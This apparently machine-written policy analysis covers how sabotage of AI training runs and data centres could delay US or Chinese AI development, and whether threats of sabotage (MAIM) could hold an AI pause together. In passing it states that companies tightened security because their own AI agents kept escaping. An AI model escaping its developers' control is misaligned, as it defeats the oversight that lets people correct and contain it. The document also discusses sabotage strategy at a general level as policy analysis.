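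Sabotage can delay a company much longer than it delays the country. If someone sabotaged OpenAI's next training run, Anthropic and Google would carry on with theirs. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so sabotaging the leader would probably set the United States back by only a few months, even if the company took a year to recover. An attacker who wanted to wipe out the American lead over China would have to hit several companies at about the same time.

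### How a training run loses time

Developers expect their runs to break down. Meta reported in 2024 that a large training run for its Llama 3 models had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults, yet the run still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training. Developers limit the lost time by regularly saving copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and restarting from the latest one. An attacker who interrupted a site's power or cooling for an afternoon, without damaging anything, might delay the run by little more than that.

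Corrupted work could cause a longer delay, because the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering began. Suppose a run takes 120 days, and on day 80 engineers discover tampering that started on day 50. They lose 30 days of training, plus the time they spend investigating. If they had noticed within a day, they would have lost one day plus the investigation. If they couldn't tell when the tampering started, they might have to begin again and lose all 80 days. A false alarm could also delay training, since a cautious company might stop a healthy run to check it.

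War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, reports that Ukrainian hackers took down a Russian data centre in April 2024 and destroyed 300 terabytes of data. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says the claim of destruction came from the hackers, so they may have exaggerated. An AI developer can guard against such a loss by keeping checkpoints at other sites, but each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the model.

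Damaged equipment would probably cause the longest delays, and a developer's best protection against them is spare computing capacity. If a data centre failed with 40 days left in a run, the developer could finish the run in about 80 days on a cluster half the size. The delay would be about 40 days plus the time to move the work, which is much shorter than a six-month wait for repairs. The developer would have to take the replacement chips from its customers or its other research.

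A developer can also make up some of the lost time if its compute grows while it waits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a developer that pauses voluntarily restarts with more chips than it had and passes later milestones faster. The same should be true after sabotage if the company's other sites keep growing. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company with four months of training left could finish in two after a six-month outage. The model would arrive four months late instead of six.

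### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-known case of cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. For months, Iranian engineers seem not to have understood why the machines were failing.

Estimates of the damage are uncertain because these centrifuges often broke anyway. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of them, roughly a tenth of those installed. It later concluded that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion but hadn't stopped Iran's stock of enriched uranium from growing.

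Estimates of the delay vary even more. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. Officials who had approved the operation also had a reason to believe a high estimate. In the RUSI Journal in 2013, Ivanka Barzashka argued that the evidence of any serious effect was inconclusive, and that the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could fix. The plausible range therefore runs from almost nothing to two years.

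Two years would be a very long delay in AI, several times the current American lead over China. But if an attack corrupted an AI company's work, the company could probably recover faster than Iran did, because restoring a checkpoint takes much less time than building a centrifuge. If an attack destroyed specialised equipment, the comparison with Iran would be closer.

Isolating a training cluster makes sabotage harder but doesn't rule it out. Stuxnet reached Natanz even though Natanz wasn't connected to the internet. Isolation would also slow ordinary research, since staff and AI agents use many of the same connections an intruder would.

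Stuxnet depended on staying hidden, and once researchers exposed it in 2010, Iran could remove it and look for similar attacks. An attacker inside an AI company would probably also lose its access once discovered, but discovery can take a long time. The American Security Project reports that Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies power and water.

During a pause, the developer could search its networks for intruders and repair the flaws they had used, as OpenAI did when it stopped training in September. A patient attacker could use the time to look for new ways in. But a failure in the first weeks after a restart would look suspicious, so investigators would probably examine it much more carefully than an ordinary fault. An attacker who wanted sabotage to pass as an accident would usually have to keep it small.

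### Gladstone AI's warning

In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The report said that Chinese spies had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI laboratories. It also warned that an adversary could compromise many of the parts in American data centres, because those parts are made in China.

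*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article for Time, describes a report that estimates an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The public version of the report sensibly leaves out the details of the attack, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

The brothers spent a year on the investigation and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers and researchers at AI companies. They also toured a large company's data centre with former special forces soldiers. Their sources described one attack in which someone stole intellectual property from an AI data centre. They also described an unsuccessful attack on a component whose failure would have shut down a similar site for months. Perrigo doesn't name the attacker in either case.

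The second case is evidence that someone has tried to disable an AI data centre, but not that such an attack would work. The six-to-twelve-month figure is a forecast from people who were arguing for much tighter security. OpenAI told Time that the claims about its security appeared outdated. The brothers accepted that security at the leading companies had improved somewhat, but thought it was still far too weak to stop a determined state.

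Repairs could be slow because many important components come mostly or only from China, and some had waiting lists of several years. The brothers expected China to delay deliveries further if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. China could then prolong an outage by withholding parts, even if it hadn't caused the damage.

National security professionals suggested that China might wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed to build the same system, and then quietly disrupt the company's work while Chinese developers finished theirs. By then, China would lose little by interrupting the research it had been copying. This is their speculation about a future crisis, and the scenario does not depend on a pause.

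### What has changed since 2025

AI companies have become more careful, partly because their own agents kept escaping. The security work OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 should hinder human intruders as well as rogue agents. Gladstone's warning is therefore out of date in its details, but it may still be broadly right, because outside reviewers still found flaws in OpenAI's systems that year.

Physical security at data centres has changed less. In June 2026 the American Security Project found that the United States still didn't treat data centres as a separate category of critical infrastructure, so no federal agency was responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. No general federal rule required background checks for people with access to AI data centres, although sites that hosted federal systems had to meet stricter standards. Companies rarely reported physical intrusions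 because they didn't have to, so it is hard to know how common they are.

American companies were also still buying circuit boards, optical equipment and liquid-cooling parts from China. Cooling depends on local utilities too, and a large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. If the cooling fails, the operator may have to shut the data centre down quickly to avoid damaging the chips.

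The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps in cyber and physical defences would cost at least an extra $2 billion by 2030, a small sum next to the $895.4 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to purchases and leases. Spare capacity would be much more expensive. A data centre that could survive any single failure would need duplicate power, cooling and AI hardware, and few companies would leave 100,000 chips idle in case of an attack. Demand for compute already exceeds supply, and as of May about 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill.

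Companies already have many sites, which gives them some protection, but a single software fault can still spread widely. In October 2025 a fault at one Amazon data centre in Virginia led to more than 6.5 million website outages, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). Amazon had largely restored its services within a day, as is typical when a fault leaves the equipment intact.

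### What drones did to Amazon's data centres

Physical damage takes much longer to repair. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history.

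Amazon's estimate of its recovery time kept growing. In an early update, quoted in Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*, the company said recovery would take "at least a day". By 3 March it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Weeks later, Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that the company expected recovery to take several months.

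In September, after Iranian strikes on its facilities, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage. In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain had taken the whole region offline.

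Most customers lost much less than this suggests, because they had already moved their work elsewhere, as Amazon had been advising since March. A company training a frontier model could also copy its checkpoints to another site, but renting a replacement for a cluster of more than 100,000 chips would be much harder. These strikes also happened during a war, when sending in repair crews was dangerous and more attacks were likely, so the damage from an isolated act of sabotage in Texas would probably be easier to repair.

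The UAE has responded by reconsidering its plans for a large AI data centre. It is considering spreading the facilities out and building them underground or making them blast-resistant, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. By contrast, US developers plan to concentrate computing in a few enormous campuses, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.

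### What if an attacker destroyed most of the chips?

The 2026 model estimates how long the United States or China would need to recover if much of its AI compute were destroyed. It covers physical attacks such as bombing, so it does not estimate delays from cyber sabotage, which might ruin a training run while leaving nearly all the chips working.

The model starts with a target, such as the amount of "effective compute" needed to build superintelligence. Effective compute takes better algorithms into account, so if a new method halves the calculations needed for the same result, each chip counts as two. The model then projects how many chips each country will have and how quickly its researchers will use them to improve their algorithms. It removes the chips destroyed in a strike and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

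There are three main scenarios:

- In a minimal strike, the attacker destroys either the largest data centres, with 50–90% of the country's compute, or the factories that supply it with advanced chips.
- In a medium strike, it destroys both.
- In a maximal strike, it destroys 90% of the country's compute as well as the factories, and then 90% of whatever new compute comes online each month.

Destroying data centres alone has very little effect on the timeline, because new chips soon replace the old ones. Destroying chip factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attacker strikes early, because by the time AI is obviously close to superintelligence, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. A medium strike stays effective for longer, and a maximal one works best.

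An attack in the last year before a country would have built superintelligence delays it by no more than three years in any scenario. Earlier attacks can cause longer delays, and the overall estimate is about one to five years. But a government that attacked early would be starting a war over a danger that many of its own officials might not yet believe in.

A simpler calculation shows why factories matter so much. The table below sets a country's compute before the strike at 100 and uses Gan's assumption that compute would double every six months without a strike. The attacker destroys 90% of the country's chips on the first day.

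| Months after the strike | No strike | Factories keep working | Factories stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 200 | 110 | 10 |
| 12 | 400 | 310 | 10 |
| 18 | 800 | 710 | 10 |

If the factories keep working, the country has more compute after six months than it had before the strike, and after a year it is only about two months behind schedule. If they stop, it still has only a tenth of its original compute.

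### How a government could soften the blow

The defending government could also concentrate the surviving chips in one project. The model assumes the government would give nine-tenths of them to the leading company, which would stop serving customers and use all its compute for AI research. This almost cancels the effect of a medium strike. After some smaller strikes, the leading company could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

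As an example with invented figures, suppose the leading company owns 20% of the country's compute and uses 37% of that (the model's assumption) to serve customers, leaving 12.6% of the national total for research. If a strike destroys half the country's compute and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest, its research compute rises to 45% of the old total, more than three times what it had. If the strike destroys 90%, its research compute falls to 9% of the old total, about 70% of what it had.

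In practice, one company couldn't immediately use all the surviving chips for a single training run, because they would be in different places and belong to different owners. Diverting the chips to training would also deprive businesses and government agencies of services they had come to depend on. A government in the middle of a war might accept that disruption, but after one act of cyber sabotage it probably wouldn't need to, because the damaged company could rent or borrow capacity.

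### Which assumptions matter most

The short delays depend heavily on the model's assumption that the defender is determined to keep racing and keeps building data centres on the original schedule, whatever that costs. Private investors might refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy had just shown it could destroy, and insurers might refuse to cover them. The government could pay instead, but if it hesitated, the delay could be much longer than the model predicts.

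The other important assumption is that AI will soon speed up its own development, so that better algorithms make up for missing chips. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites (a factor of 3 to 60 each year), algorithms alone would make up for losing 90% of a country's chips in about 25 months at the slowest and 7 months at the fastest. But losing chips would slow the research that produces those algorithms, so both figures are probably too short.

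*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties progress much more closely to chips. It measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and concludes that if compute grew half as fast, so would task length. Its assumptions rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If those assumptions are right, destroying chips or otherwise keeping a developer short of compute would cause longer delays than in the 2026 model.

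Attacks on data centres seem unlikely to stop AI development permanently. *Against racing to AGI* points out that some advances don't depend on large clusters, so it is hard to see how sabotage would prevent them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress, because engineers would still know what they had learned before the attack and could continue small experiments on whatever chips survived.

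### Why China would find such an attack harder

To delay a restarted run by several years, an attacker would have to destroy several dozen sites, some with many separate buildings. China would have more to destroy than the United States would, because the United States has far more compute. In the model, China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of a strike, as Washington makes it harder to smuggle or rent chips.

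China's armed forces are also less able than America's to strike targets across an ocean. They could reach the chip factories in Taiwan more easily, but Chinese companies depend on many of the same factories for the Nvidia chips they buy or smuggle. The United States would probably retaliate against Chinese data centres, and China could end up further behind than before. The model's author considers a pre-emptive Chinese strike almost infeasible.

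Distance matters much less in a cyberattack, so China's disadvantage there is probably smaller. China also makes many of the parts an American data centre would need for repairs, though American developers don't depend on it for their best chips. If an accident or an attack damaged an American site, China could prolong the outage by delivering parts late, and the US might struggle to prove the delay was deliberate.

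## Would a threat of sabotage hold a pause together or end it?

China might be able to keep an American pause in place without attacking anything. If Washington believed that restarting would provoke an attack whose harm would outweigh the benefits of restarting, it might stay paused. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang turned this idea into a general theory. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

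Under MAIM, a state would not bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing how great powers may soon behave, not advocating attacks on anyone's AI facilities. But they also recommend ways to make such a standoff more stable. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* therefore considers MAIM separately as a prediction and as a recommendation. Someone could believe that China would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence and still think the threat of sabotage is a terrible way to keep the peace.

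Hendrycks's main example of a project worth sabotaging is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs build their own successors without human help. An American company that resumed an ordinary training run would be far short of that. MAIM isn't a theory about pauses, and for it to protect one, China would have to extend the threat to a much earlier step.

Applied to an American restart, the argument has four premises: China would find the resulting American dominance intolerable, China could detect the restart, sabotage could stop it, and Washington would believe the threat.

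### Would China find a restart intolerable?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and might neutralise their nuclear arsenals. No promise to use the technology peacefully would reassure those rivals, who would still be in danger if the AI escaped its makers' control.

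In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain such an advantage when their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" rather than in a sudden leap, and to arrive in some fields long before others. Many of its benefits would take years to become products or weapons. If he is right, no single training run would be important enough to justify a war.

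Beijing's expectations matter most here. Delaney puts the chance at about 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He has some doubts because many influential people in China don't think current language models will lead to superintelligence, and because even a superintelligent AI might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. The chance that China would expect the same from an ordinary restart of training must be lower, since Chinese policymakers seem to think takeoff is distant.

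A pause might change Chinese leaders' minds. If the American government stopped training because it considered the next models dangerous, it would be telling Beijing that restarting was dangerous. Chips would also accumulate during a long pause, so the first American training runs after it might worry China more than the last ones before it.

### Which line would the United States have to cross?

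A threat of sabotage needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. In an essay that MIRI published as his personal view, David Abecassis argues that MAIM doesn't have one. Models that are better at programming are also better at AI research, developers can't predict how capable their next model will be, and they can keep improving it after training. A company could automate its research so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. Abecassis also worries that once AIs do all the research, a rival might not have time to notice and respond.

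Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be.

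An ambiguous threat would work less well during a pause. Companies would still be serving customers, testing models and running small experiments, and an observer could mistake some of this for the start of a frontier training run. If China's threat were vague, American companies could obey every rule and still not know whether they were safe from sabotage.

A pause can set a much clearer line, such as a ban on training runs above a set size. Abecassis recommends earlier lines that outsiders can monitor, based on chip factories or how concentrated compute is in data centres. An open restart would be even easier to see, because Washington would presumably announce it.

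But drawing the line earlier, at a limit on training, makes the threat harder to believe. Crossing that limit might bring the United States only slightly closer to superintelligence, and China would have to risk war over that small step. A recursion would justify a larger risk, but China might notice it too late. This trade-off may be the theory's hardest problem.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see without inspections. It would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. In a verified pause, inspectors would already be in place, so the problem would arise only if one side expelled them.

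### Would a delay be enough?

The delay estimates suggest that a cyberattack on one company would probably set the United States back by a few months, and that a longer delay would require acts of war. In tabletop exercises where players act as governments, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects, which slows both teams but doesn't stop them. He concludes that a delay wouldn't deter a state that hoped for permanent dominance.

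Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay is still useful because the threatened state would have to spend money on defences instead of research. It might also choose less risky methods if its rival reserved the worst attacks for the most dangerous methods.

Their reply works better for a pause than for a race to superintelligence. A government that broke a pause to gain four months would be worse off if sabotage then delayed it by six. But if it expected the restart to bring lasting dominance, it might accept a six-month delay and keep training.

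The threat might also weaken over time, deterring a restart in the first year of a pause but not in the third. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether a state could sabotage its rival repeatedly, since each side would strengthen its defences and the usable methods might eventually run out.

Delaney suggests a method that might work without stopping training. China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or claim that it had, and the US military might then be afraid to use the model. Making such a claim would take almost no effort, so Washington might not believe it.

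### Would Washington believe the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well take the chance and go ahead. To deter a restart, China would therefore have to threaten more than the loss of the restarted run. Abecassis thinks this would push MAIM towards attacks on targets unrelated to AI, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

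Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes, so that each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Threats to take the lower steps are easier to believe. Stokes, the former Obama administration official who wants Washington to prepare for attacks on Chinese facilities, writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option.

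Unfortunately, the most believable steps would also have the least effect. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Few Americans would believe a Chinese threat to start a nuclear war over a training run.

Critics have also asked how a state would know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on this, because the risk of sabotage deters a project whoever is responsible. But they also say in the same essay that early attacks can be used to show a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is less able to do this, because if American engineers thought a failed cooling system was an accident, they would repair it and continue.

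Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if it expected to be disempowered, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these by his earlier 70% gives about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgements about a race to superintelligence, and the first two would presumably be lower for an ordinary restart.

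The United States might be more likely to back down during a pause than during a race. A president who stopped a race under Chinese pressure would look weak, but one who kept an existing pause could say he was acting on American safety concerns. That excuse would be much less convincing if China had made its threat in public.

Leaders would also have to agree on what was at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja think many national security analysts already understand the argument. But *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with senior national security figures, found no consensus on how to preserve stability in a world with powerful AI. One interviewee, the retired general Jack Shanahan, said decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it can't add four-digit numbers. An official who believed the second claim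 might not take a threat over AI training seriously until it was too late.

### What sabotage and false alarms do to the payoffs

The earlier payoff model can include sabotage. All the numbers are illustrative. As before, a pause that both sides keep is worth 2 to each, undetected resumption is worth 10 and a race is worth −2, which means that the chance of detection, d, has to exceed 67%. Now suppose that a state which detects a restart sabotages it with probability s, and otherwise joins the race. Being sabotaged is worth −10. Resuming is then worth, on average:

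10(1 − d) + d[−2(1 − s) − 10s] = 10 − (12 + 8s)d

This is less than 2 if d exceeds 8 / (12 + 8s). The required chance of detection falls from 67% with no threat of sabotage to 50% at s = 0.5. Even certain sabotage (s = 1) would reduce it only to 40%, so the threat can't make up for very poor monitoring.

The monitors might also make mistakes. Let f be the chance that a state which is still holding looks as if it has resumed, and that its rival responds as it would to a real restart. Holding is then worth:

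2(1 − f) + f[−2(1 − s) − 10s] = 2 − (4 + 8s)f

If f is 0.2, holding is worth 1.2 without the threat of sabotage and 0.4 with it. The table compares the cases, and its last row covers an agreement that allows sabotage only after proof of a violation.

| Case | s | f | Value of holding | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage, no false alarms | 0 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Sabotage, no false alarms | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
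| No sabotage, some false alarms | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Sabotage, some false alarms | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Sabotage only after proof | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 51% |

The threat of sabotage discourages cheating even when there are false alarms, because it lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence from 73% to 60%. But it also makes the pause much less attractive to a government that intends to comply. If compliance triggered a false alarm more than half the time, keeping to the pause would be worth less to that government than an ordinary race.

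*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM can't produce a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. That goes too far for this simple model, where both sides keeping the pause is an equilibrium whenever detection is good enough. The paper's other objection, that uncertainty increases the risk of miscalculation, is much stronger.

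The model also leaves out the risks of sabotage for the state that carries it out. Suppose successful sabotage is worth 0 to that state and a war −30. Racing is worth −2, so sabotage is better only if the chance of war is below about 7%. A state too far behind to race would otherwise get −6, the payoff for staying paused while its rival advances, so it could accept a chance of war of up to 20%. A threat is therefore more believable from a country that can't compete. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI. If a pause between Washington and Beijing ended in a restart, the danger of Russian sabotage would remain.

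Washington might also mistake an ordinary failure at an American data centre for the sabotage China had threatened, and retaliate. Without the threat, officials would have less reason to suspect an attack.

### How a threat could bring the restart forward

The analysis so far has treated the chance of detection as fixed, but a threatened government would try to reduce it. It might hide its chips, divide training among small sites or move the work to military bases. Suppose compliant behaviour causes a false alarm a fifth of the time, and spies and inspectors can detect 75% of restarts. Without a threat of sabotage, the pause survives because it needs only 73% detection. The threat lowers that requirement to 60%, but if it also drives enough work into hiding to reduce detection to 55%, the pause fails.

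Stronger defences could have the same effect even if nobody planned to cheat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardens its AI projects and refuses inspections shows belligerent intentions. Yet American companies have good reasons to improve their security during a pause, such as keeping out thieves and stopping their own agents from escaping. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and stop them without missiles. That position would be hard to defend if companies were using the pause partly to protect their models' weights.

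According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to watch the project and sabotage it. It is doubtful that anyone could build security that meets both conditions. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if defences became good enough to stop covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

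A serious Chinese threat would probably also lead the US government to take more control of AI development. Officials could then combine companies' projects, guard the sites and classify the work. A government running its own project could keep to a pause more reliably than several competing companies. But it could also resume in secret, at the sites it would be least willing to open to foreign inspectors, and its generals would have an interest in completing the project.

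The most direct danger is a race to reach superintelligence before the attack. Mazarr points out that the first state to reach it might be able to prevent its rival from attacking at all. If American officials expected sabotage sooner or later, they might resume training early and go as fast as possible. Chinese officials would have a similar reason to act early, because a security update could remove the access they relied on. Mazarr and his colleagues warn that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

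Mazarr would replace the threats with formal commitments by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. He would back these with better intelligence and continued investment in AI. He also wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that no one would be tempted to strike first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They say their strategy isn't meant to restrict the pace of progress.

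A promise not to attack would fit well with a pause. Hiding sites to protect them from attack would not, because inspectors couldn't check them. Spare parts, backup power and copies of checkpoints at declared sites would give some of the same protection.

### Sabotage as treaty enforcement

Barnett and Scher describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening one another and need little cooperation. They rate its risk of war as high, the risk of losing control of AI as medium and the risk of misuse as low. Its stability depends on how well countries can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout would take, because each state has to detect and stop a rival's project within that time.

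Countries could improve all three through agreements. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory, as a precedent for better monitoring. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries scrapped existing warships, is a precedent for dismantling data centres to lengthen breakout times. Governments could also promise not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. With enough of these measures, the standoff would begin to resemble what Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, a shared ability to monitor and halt dangerous AI development. They prefer an Off Switch to the standoff because two countries that had stopped threatening each other could still build an uncontrollable AI for commercial reasons.

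Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to agreements. They argue that wary states wouldn't accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations. They are probably right that a promise alone would not be enough, but the other side could respond to a violation by resuming training instead of resorting to sabotage.

An agreement could make sabotage less dangerous by setting conditions for it. Inspectors would have to find evidence of a violation, the accused government would have a chance to explain or shut down the run, and any attack would have to be limited to the equipment involved. In the payoff table, cutting false alarms from 20% to 2% raises the value of holding from 0.4 to 1.8. But a higher standard of proof would let some real violations go unpunished, and a long investigation might give the violator time to finish the run.

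The MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues relies on verification because the parties wouldn't trust each other. One MIRI researcher has discussed penalties as severe as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a similar proposal in Time in 2023, writing that the members of an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Abecassis describes Yudkowsky's proposal as being about violations by a country outside the agreement.

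A violation by the United States would be much harder to punish. The two countries leading the draft's coalition would also be the two most capable of building superintelligence. Other members could impose sanctions on Washington, but only a few have the means to attack it, and all would have to fear retaliation. Legal permission would make a Chinese cyberattack less surprising and perhaps easier for other countries to accept, but it wouldn't make an American president more willing to accept one.

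Plan A would build the means of enforcement in advance by putting each country's data centres within reach of the other's military. Friedman objects that this could tempt either side to seize or destroy them first, or to act hastily during a false alarm. Nuclear forces deter partly because enough would survive an attack to strike back. Data centres built to be easy to destroy would be valuable hostages, and their owners might feel they had to use them before losing them.

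A formal treaty may not be possible. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI considers one a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He and his brother Edouard, also of Gladstone, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that they expect a deadly AI accident to drive Trump and Xi into direct talks. They want enforcement tools ready before the accident, and warn that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist yet. Monitoring of a deal made in a crisis would therefore be weakest at the start, when a mistaken attack would be most likely.

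### Plan B: resume slowly and slow China down

The AI Futures Project has a fallback, Plan B, for when diplomacy fails. Lifland writes that the United States should first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown, along the lines of Plan A or the MIRI agreement. The United States would turn to Plan B only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. It would then resume research and development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and work to slow China down.

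In the AI 2040 scenario, the campaign against China is meant to gain time for safety research and can escalate to strikes on data centres and chip factories. If sabotage halved China's pace, from k = 1 to k = 0.5 in the earlier formula, a seven-month lead would last through 14 months of a full American stop instead of seven. But China would have strong reason to retaliate, and American data centres would be equally attractive targets.

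Plan B could help the talks by making a deal look better to China, which would know that refusing one wouldn't leave it free to catch up while the United States waited. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Under Plan B, such pressure would work only if Beijing also believed that accepting a deal would stop the campaign.

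The United States would also decide for itself when the talks had failed. An administration that wanted to resume could make demands that China was sure to refuse, then cite the refusal as proof that China was determined to race. China might suspect this from the start, especially if it discovered American hackers preparing for Plan B during the talks. The initial pause would then look like a manoeuvre and lose much of its value as a signal.

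Washington could reduce this suspicion by announcing what would count as failure and by starting with measures it could easily reverse, such as tighter export controls. Trade restrictions would also anger Beijing, but the two governments have much experience negotiating their removal.

Sabotage would be much harder to undo. Any later pause would require China to declare where its AI chips were and let foreigners inspect them. After an American campaign against China's data centres, Chinese officials would have to assume that the declaration could serve as a list of targets and that inspectors might be looking for weaknesses as well as violations.
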